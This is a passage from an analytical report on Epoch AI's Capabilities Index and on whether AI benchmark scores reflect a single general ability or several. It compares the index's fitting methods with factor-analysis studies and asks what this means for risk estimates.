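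Optimisation for benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. The index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. This bias would not widen the published intervals, which only cover uncertainty within the fit. It would distort risk estimates, because an open model and a closed one with the same index would differ in real ability.

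A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI value. Epoch AI then uses all of the model's scores, including those close to 0% or 100%. An earlier version of the rule required four scores of any size. The stricter version makes sense because four scores of 99% show that a model is good but not how good. But it could delay the index value of a very strong new model until testers have run it on enough hard benchmarks, and a risk analyst would most want the number during that delay.

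#### The anchors

The formula depends only on α_b(C_m − D_b), so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes nothing. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone has to fix the zero point and the size of the unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

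The two anchors have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 (score 149.6), 9 points for the original GPT-4 (126.2), and 39 points for a small 2023 model (54.3). The most capable models also fall outside the anchors' range, and a new flagship will usually score further above it than any earlier model.

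### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) and the one in Epoch AI's current documentation use the same formula but estimate it differently.

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Least squares, with a small penalty on large values | Bayesian, with a beta distribution for scores |
| Noise | Treats all scores alike | Differs by benchmark and shrinks near 0% and 100% |
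| Scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
| Models included | At least four benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |

Least-squares fitting minimises the sum of the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. A 5-point gap counts equally whether the expected score is 50% or 99%. This is unrealistic because scores can't exceed 100% and vary less near that limit.

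The Bayesian version uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation around it is:

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If that is 10 points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A 5-point gap between the actual and expected scores is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range but strong evidence against the expected score near the top. This could be a problem for benchmarks that contain errors. Ho and colleagues note that some have high error rates, which keep even a perfect model below 100%. The formula has no separate ceiling, so it could treat part of that shortfall as a lack of capability, although a larger σ_b would absorb some of it.

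A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the data to narrow it. Epoch AI gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat starting ranges, so their estimates depend almost entirely on the scores. The slopes and noise levels of all benchmarks share a common scale, which is estimated from the data. A new benchmark with only a few scores therefore gets a slope closer to those of the other benchmarks than its own scores alone would give. This probably helps with a problem in the least-squares version, where Ho and colleagues thought their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were somewhat too high because most models had scored close to zero on them.

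The output is a probability distribution over each model's capability. Epoch AI reports the mean as the ECI, along with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This interval should contain the model's capability with 90% probability if the assumptions hold, including the assumption that there is only one capability to estimate.

#### When the method changed and whether scores moved

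Epoch AI's methodology page gives no date for the change, but it probably came after 1 September 2026, because Epoch AI's analysis of the data from that day used 500 bootstrap samples. Bootstrapping repeats a fit on resampled data to see how much the results vary, which a Bayesian fit doesn't need to do. The page also doesn't compare scores before and after the change, so its effect on the index is unclear.

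According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI had earlier switched from scoring each setting of a model separately to giving each model one score, based on its best result across settings. In the first tables, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. The September 2026 data is consistent with the report, with one row for each model.

Scores changed considerably between the early table, whose newest model dates from September 2025, and the September 2026 data. For models with several settings, the early score given here is the highest across those settings.

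| Model | Early table | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

None of these models changed between the two dates. The best-setting rule probably explains part of the shift, and new benchmark results explain some of it too, since Epoch AI refits everything together whenever data arrives. Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points this way, as much as the frontier gains in about five months. Analysts who have fitted a risk curve to one edition of the index therefore need to refit it before using it with a later edition.

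### The latest values

In the 1 September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest ECI, at 162.5. The newest models in that data came out on 13 August.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
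| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Four models are within 1.5 points of each other, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data aren't enough to determine which is the most capable. The gaps between the models may be more certain than the intervals suggest, because all four lie beyond the upper anchor and a small error in the anchors would shift their values in the same direction. Claude Fable 5's interval is still 6.4 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress at the frontier, and an analyst who uses its index value in a risk estimate has to include that uncertainty.

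Epoch AI also forecast the ECI of the next record model. It fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they came out, then computed a prediction interval by refitting the line in each of the 500 bootstrap samples and adding the scatter of the models around it. If the next record model appears on 1 January 2027, its forecast ECI is 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Estimating a rate of harmful behaviour from that ECI would need a second prediction with its own error.

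### What Ho and colleagues did with the scale

Ho and colleagues first checked whether the results made sense. The fit ranked recent models such as GPT-5 above older ones such as o3, without any information about dates. The expected scores explained on average 81% of the variance in the actual scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures are fairly high for a one-number summary, but they are weaker evidence than a held-out test because the formula was fitted to the same data. The estimated capabilities also correlated with METR's time horizons.

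#### The trend

On the paper's scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models, which came from several companies, were within 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

Ho and colleagues also tested how a forecast made in September 2024 would have done. It would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The test is informative because the researchers deliberately chose the hardest moment to forecast from, and the error was still small.

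A rough calculation suggests that the forecast has held up since. In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and the trend is about 13 points a year. Adding ten months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's ECI of 150 gives 161 for June 2026, and the actual record that month was 162.5. But this was a short extrapolation from a period of steady growth, the kind of forecast most likely to succeed.

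#### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. To measure this, Ho and colleagues assumed a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Only compute changes within a model family, so the slope of the line gives k. The frontier's b rises over the years as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with compute reduced by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

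k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute a developer needed therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

The uncertainty is very large, with a full range of 1 to 50. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The low k for Llama 3.1 causes most of this spread, because when extra compute seems to add little capability, the calculation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is lower for Llama 3.1, and they trust that estimate less. Ruan and colleagues had found similar differences between families.

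#### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems start to speed up AI research, capabilities could grow much faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index would detect this by simulating models whose capability growth suddenly doubled while benchmark difficulty kept rising at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores from the simulated capabilities and difficulties, fitted the index to those scores, and looked for a break in the trend of frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if growth after the break exceeded growth before it by a set factor.

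With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times longer. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The method also reported an acceleration when growth was constant, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period. If there is a 10% chance that an acceleration is under way, and the method would catch it 90% of the time, an alarm raises that chance to only about 21%, because false alarms outnumber real ones by almost four to one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

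On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later dated a 90% acceleration to the same month, but both results come from much the same benchmark data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared model types instead of dates and estimated growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

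#### Limits that the paper states

Ho and colleagues list several limits. Their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and many of the benchmarks are unrealistic. Scores depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the computation a model uses to answer, all of which may differ in practical use. The scale leaves out speed and price. They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose one to see whether the simplest approach would work.

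### What a single scale rules out

The formula implies that the expected ranking of models is the same on every benchmark. If model A has a higher capability than model B, the difference α_b(C_A − C_B) is positive for every benchmark because every slope is positive, so A's expected score is always higher. Only the size of the gap varies between benchmarks. If B beats A on some benchmark, the fit can only treat the result as noise.

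Some reversals are noise, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and testers use different prompts and scaffolds. But a single scale cannot represent a model that is worse than another in general and really better at one kind of task.

Reversals are easy to find. In the early ECI table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 133.6 and Google's Gemma 3 27B has 129.6, yet Gemma scored 20% on the mock mathematics exam and Claude 9%. Chance could explain one such pair, but it is a much less plausible explanation when the prediction errors follow a pattern by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which asks a model to identify where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and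 colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills, and it fits with a second component that other work found in almost the same data.

The same problem affects risk estimates when two models have the same index but one is much better at programming. The formula predicts equal scores on a test of network intrusion, but the model that is better at programming would probably score higher. Adding more general benchmarks makes the index more precise but doesn't close this gap. The gap would show up as scatter around the risk curve, and the prediction interval would include it only if the models used to fit the curve were as specialised as the model being assessed.

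Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index draws on many benchmarks that are not in the general index, which suggests that Epoch AI did not think the general index covered the subject well enough. Only one of the 38 benchmarks in the December 2025 paper was on cybersecurity. Anthropic has adopted a version of the ECI method for its risk evaluations, according to the online methodology note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

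## The case that benchmark scores hold several abilities

Some models are better at one kind of task than their index suggests. If that task is dangerous, the index understates the risk. How often this happens depends on how much of the variation in scores a single factor leaves out. Researchers have reported that it leaves out from about a fifth to about a half.

The largest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), a PCA of the scores behind the ECI. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that a general factor left about a third of the variation among 591 open models unexplained. The table lists these results alongside those of studies from earlier sections. Ruan and colleagues, like Ilić and Gignac, used models that are no longer current.

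| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | PCA on scores that were not standardised | nearly 80% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | PCA | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis with one factor | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with a second, narrower factor | 65.6% |
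| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | ECI benchmarks created since 2023 | PCA after filling in missing scores | about half |

PC1's share of the variance also varies with the type of model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that PC1 explained 78.3% of the variance for base models and 70.8% for chat models, which developers train further to act as assistants.

### Why the shares differ

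PC1's share of the variance depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, even when the models stay the same. In the correlations Ilić and Gignac published for their twelve tests, the six tests of knowledge and reading have a mean correlation of 0.94, so by the formula in the first section PC1 would hold at least 95% of their variance. The five mathematics tests have a mean correlation of 0.64, which gives 71%. Part of this gap is probably noise, because four of the mathematics tests have only 29 to 53 questions. Nine of the twelve tests come from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none covers spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated their general factor.

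The share of variance attributed to a general factor also depends on the method. The mean correlation among all twelve tests is 0.73, so the first component in a PCA would account for at least 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac report 65.6% for the same scores because their model assigns some of the shared variance to a second factor.

A wide range of ability among models also raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all models. Among a group of models whose scores on one benchmark have half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to about 0.72.

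Researchers handle missing scores in different ways. Krakauer dropped incomplete models. Ruan and colleagues had few gaps and filled them from PC1, so the filled scores agree with PC1 by construction. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, probably for a much larger share of the table.

### Three factors in early language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, argued that language models have three distinct abilities. They analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language-model tests. A procedure that weighs fit against simplicity selected three factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

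The factors are named after the tasks with the highest loadings. Comprehension covers tasks such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. Language modelling is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. Reasoning covers mathematics problems and pattern puzzles.

The best evidence that these abilities are distinct is how they relate to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If one training step can raise one ability and lower another, a single index can't describe the change. But only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and five of those were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

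The three-factor model also fits the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. This is not surprising with 29 models and 27 tasks, so Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks into almost the same three groups.

However, both analyses use the same 29 models, and the reasoning factor depends heavily on two of them. The published factor scores are 3.58 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 3.11 for text-davinci-002, while no other model scores above 1.04. These two related models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. The factor could be a real ability that only they had at the time, or it could reflect some other difference between them and the rest.

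The same data would also support a dominant general factor. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, so PC1 would hold at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation, which redistributes the shared variance among the factors to make them easier to interpret. Their factors still correlate with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and those correlations contain most of the general factor. The 33% is a share of variance after rotation, so it is not evidence against a general factor.

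### A general factor with a narrower one

Ilić and Gignac tested a structure they had specified in advance. They took four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge), assigned three tests to each, and placed a general factor above all four. This method, called confirmatory factor analysis, checks whether the assumed structure can reproduce the observed correlations.

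The planned model failed because it gave negative variances for two of the four abilities, which is impossible. A one-factor model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on a measure where the required value was 0.95. A two-factor model scored 0.870 but gave one test a loading of 1.07, a sign of an unstable solution.

Ilić and Gignac then fitted a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one. The general factor had a mean loading of 0.81. The second factor covered knowledge and reading and had a mean loading of 0.50, so it explains roughly a quarter of the variance in a typical test of that kind. The model fitted well on three of four measures, but only after they allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share extra variance. They chose the structure after seeing the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a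 model planned in advance.

#### Why a standard check can miss a second factor

Researchers usually decide how many factors to keep by parallel analysis. They generate random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the components of the real data that are larger than the corresponding components of the random data. Parallel analysis indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, although a single factor fitted the data badly. They note that the procedure picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

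Parallel analysis also kept one factor for Zhu, whose first component had a size of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79 from random data. The component sizes add up to 12, the number of benchmarks, so the first component left only 2.47 for the other eleven. A second factor that took half of that would have a size of about 1.2, which random data can easily match. A dominant first factor therefore makes it hard for a real second factor to pass the test, so parallel analysis is good evidence that the first factor is real but much weaker evidence that there is no second one.

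#### Abilities that the battery leaves out

Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the benchmarks test. The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* all load highly on one factor, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA. But the factor does not explain 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a command line.

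The researchers then gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. This looks like a separate visual ability, but the evidence is weak. With ten models, the 95% interval for the 0.09 correlation is about −0.57 to 0.69. The 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and only one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

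### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI found a second component in much the same data that produces the ECI. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across settings. It filled each missing score by averaging the results on that benchmark from the five models with the most similar known scores, giving closer models more weight (k-nearest-neighbours imputation).

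The first component has only positive weights, the largest of which is 0.30 for GPQA. The second has both positive and negative weights. The table lists its largest weights, which account for just over 80% of the sum of its squared weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
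| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at long practical tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to other models. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component does not measure general ability. None of these ten models is current.

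In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the later ones were consistent with noise. Models sort by developer along the second component, which is extra evidence that it is real, because the PCA had no information about developers. But imputation could have exaggerated this pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so their scores would be used to fill in many of its missing results, making the family look more uniform than it is. Epoch AI treats the component as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

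The seven benchmarks that matter most on the second component have little influence on the first, general component, and only FrontierMath Tier 4 is among the twelve with the largest weights on it. Tests in which a model operates a computer probably resemble network intrusion more than exam questions do, so the general component may be least informative about some of the abilities that matter most for risk.

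### Item response theory with several abilities

IRT can also represent several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) sets out the standard extension, in which each model has a list of abilities and each question has a matching list of loadings. With two abilities, the formula is:

expected score = σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, k₁ and k₂ are the benchmark's loadings on them, and d sets its difficulty. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in programming and 0 in knowledge, and model B has 0 and 2. On a programming benchmark with loadings of 1 and 0.2 and a d of 1, the formula gives A a score of 73% and B a score of 35%. On a knowledge benchmark with loadings of 0.2 and 1 and the same d, the scores are reversed, which can't happen with a single index.

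However, the scores alone do not determine what the abilities are. An analyst could replace programming and knowledge with a general ability, which is the average of the two, and a lean towards programming, which is half the difference. A becomes 1 and 1, and B becomes 1 and −1. If the loadings on the programming benchmark change to 1.2 for general ability and 0.8 for the lean, the formula gives the same scores as before. "Two separate abilities" and "one general ability plus a specialism" are therefore two descriptions of the same data. Part of the disagreement between the studies is about which description to use, and no score matrix can settle that.

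*SkillEval* (2026) cites this problem and poor interpretability as reasons to avoid such models for evaluation. It instead estimates a skill profile for each of 3,811 AI models from their answers to 9,523 questions. *Beyond Scores* (2026) keeps the IRT approach but specifies in advance, in a table, which of 35 mathematical abilities each question requires. This fixes the meaning of the abilities, but the results depend on the table's accuracy.

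#### A four-axis version of the ECI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggested a version of its index with several dimensions as future work. In 2026 researchers built one with four dimensions and added human test-takers at nine levels, from the average person to a committee of experts. Comparing people with models clearly shows the problem with a single index. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy but score near chance on GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

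The table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. When the researchers fitted the statistical model without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. They therefore required that experts be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and nudged the estimates for each new release in a model family above those for the one before it. The runs then agreed on four abilities, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

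Four of the ten runs still placed the human levels differently, mostly on the agentic axis. The legacy axis depends largely on old benchmarks that nobody has run on current flagship models. The assumptions also build in some generality, because they favour solutions in which experts and newer models are better at everything.

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. This is good evidence that the scores reflect several abilities in a group that includes humans, where a single axis is bound to fit poorly. It is less clear how much of the improvement would remain among AI models alone.

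The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This may be wrong for a network attack, which can fail at any step. If an attack needs three separate skills and a model has a 90%, 90% and 10% chance at the three steps, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, while the average of the three chances is 63%. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs every skill at once, but the fit did not converge.

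Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a simpler alternative. People decide which benchmarks belong to each subject, so the meaning of each index is clear. However, two of the indices may still measure mostly the same ability.

### Scales that people define in advance

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that PCA, factor analysis and IRT all measure a model relative to the other models in the data, so the results change whenever someone adds new models. The changes between editions of the ECI are an example.

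Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions from 0 to 5 or more, each covering one kind of demand. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

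OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For example, a classic puzzle about a character with a false belief may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The model's ratings agreed well with those a panel of five people had settled on.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from that model's results alone, using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

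The profiles differed in ways that a single index would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering, including some small ones, did better on reasoning and on modelling other minds. The 15 models, which include OpenAI's o1 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, all date from early 2025 or before, so none is current.

#### Predictions for new questions

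Zhou and colleagues tested whether the 19 ratings of a question predict if a model will answer it correctly. They trained a predictor for each of the 15 models on that model's results. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore transfer better than the alternatives, although 0.75 still leaves many errors. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell most for models that reason at length, by 0.05 to 0.11, which is a concern because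 most leading models now work that way.

Fewer scales may be enough, since predictors that used only the six most useful ratings did about as well as those with all 19. This supports the view that a model has more than one relevant ability but far fewer than 18.

The main attraction for risk estimates is that an analyst could rate the demands of a dangerous task and compare them with a model's profile without running the task. The method is not yet reliable enough for this. The benchmarks are text-only and include few tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The questions were already too easy for the best models in the study, since o1 answered 84% correctly. The method also needs results from each new model, so it cannot forecast a model that does not exist yet.

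### The reply from correlations

The main counterargument is that benchmarks on different subjects still rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks overall, 0.79 between those in the same category, and 0.68 between those in different categories. If programming and mathematics were unrelated abilities, the correlation across categories would be close to zero.

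The difference between a correlation of 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them isn't negligible. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other explains, which is 46% across categories and 62% within them. Epoch AI used only four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other), so the comparison is weak evidence about more distant abilities. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and with so few models a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is much more stable.

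Epoch AI also correlated the ECI with each benchmark separately. The median correlation was 0.90, which is partly circular because the ECI is calculated from the same benchmarks. The lowest was 0.46, so the index explains only about a fifth of the variation in models' rankings on that benchmark.

Prediction is a better test than correlation, and a single score predicts well. On Zhu's held-out scores, three factors did only slightly better than a plain average, and worse under a different method. The extra factors may therefore not be worth adding for a typical economic or professional task.

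### When a small second factor matters

A factor's share of the variance in a battery shows how much it matters for the average benchmark, but a risk analyst usually cares about one task. The second factor might explain only 5% of the variance in a general battery and still matter a great deal for network intrusion.

Suppose scores on an intrusion test load 0.6 on the general factor and 0.6 on an unrelated second factor for practical computer work. The general factor explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the intrusion scores, and the two factors together explain 72%. An analyst who predicts the intrusion scores from the index alone makes a typical error of 0.8 standard deviations. Adding the second factor reduces the error to about 0.53.

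The error can be large for individual models. Suppose the log-odds of completing an intrusion equal the general factor plus 0.8 times the second factor. Two models both have an average index value, but one is 1.5 units above average on the second factor and the other is 1.5 below. The first succeeds 77% of the time and the second 23%. A rule that requires extra safeguards above a set index value would treat them the same.

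An analyst can look for specialism by plotting intrusion results against the index and checking whether the models above the curve share something, such as a developer or a high programming score. This requires models with similar index values but different strengths. Successive flagships from one developer can't provide that comparison, because their general ability and specialism may improve together.

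## The case that the general factor reflects model size and release date

Benchmark scores may be correlated simply because newer and larger models do better at almost everything. On this view, the general factor mostly reflects a model's release date and size, and it need not be an ability. Release dates are public, so an index that only repeated them would add no information to a risk estimate.

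### A date trend that looks like an ability

Suppose a model's score on each of five benchmarks is the sum of a trend and some noise. The trend depends only on the release date and is the same for all five, while the noise is independent across benchmarks. Across the models in the table, the standard deviation is 2 for the trend and 1 for the noise.

Each benchmark then has a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. Two benchmarks share only the trend, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. The formula from the first section gives PC1's share:

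(1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84%

All five loadings are equal, at 0.447, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found in real data. With enough models, parallel analysis would also keep exactly one component. But among models released at the same time, the trend is constant, so scores differ only by noise. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of zero, so a model's mathematics score does not help predict its programming score. PC1's share of the variance falls to 20%, the minimum for five benchmarks.

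Series that drift over time can produce large components even without a common trend. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports a simulation of 100 variables over 100 points in time, some of which drift instead of varying around a fixed level. Although the variables were all independent of one another, the first three components seemed to account for 38% of the variance, whereas they would account for about 11% without any drift. The simulation did not involve AI, but a matrix of benchmark scores with models in order of release is also a set of drifting series.

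Epoch AI acknowledges the problem in its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that the models' order can differ between benchmarks. In the worked example, halving the spread of the trend cuts the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, and halving it again cuts it to 0.2. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 therefore depends partly on which models testers happened to run.

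### What remains after removing the date

One way to test the trend explanation is to fit a line to each benchmark's scores against release date, subtract it, and repeat the analysis on the residuals. The general factor's share of the variance should fall sharply if the factor is only a date trend, and stay the same if it is unrelated to release date.

| Data | Share before | Share after removing the date |
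|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 5 benchmarks | 84% | 20% |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, 4 benchmarks, 22 models | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks, 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model, 89 models | 90.2% | 66.1% |

In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA) of the variance in scores, and scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. But the residuals left after accounting for release date are all positively correlated, so models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too.

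Zhu's results are less certain. He set a threshold of 15 points in advance for the fall in the first factor's share, and the share fell by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. That interval is too wide to show whether release date matters a lot or not at all. His shares also aren't directly comparable with the others, because the largest of three factors can't hold less than a third of the common variance.

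Later models have better data and algorithms, as Zhu points out, so removing the date trend can also remove real progress. If a single ability had improved steadily since 2019, subtracting the trend would remove most of that ability. The method also doesn't account for size differences between models released on the same day, such as a flagship and a small model, and these differences could keep the residuals correlated.

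Prediction is a better test, because if scores followed only a date trend, an index could not predict a benchmark better than the release date does. In the worked example, the release date explains 80% of the variance in a sixth benchmark built the same way as the other five. The average of those five explains only 76%, because it contains noise. In Zhu's test on professional and agentic benchmarks, release timing and scale explained 46% of the held-out variance, while the plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

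This is good evidence against the pure trend, although the comparison somewhat favours the index because all settings of one model have the same release date, so the date can't explain any differences between them. Adding information such as the date to the three factors brought no further improvement, which suggests that the scores already contain most of the useful information in the date.

### Model size and the structured capabilities model

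Kearns studied size using open models, whose parameter counts are public. He cites two earlier signs that general factors are related to size. The comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and a curve fitted to size explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

#### The data

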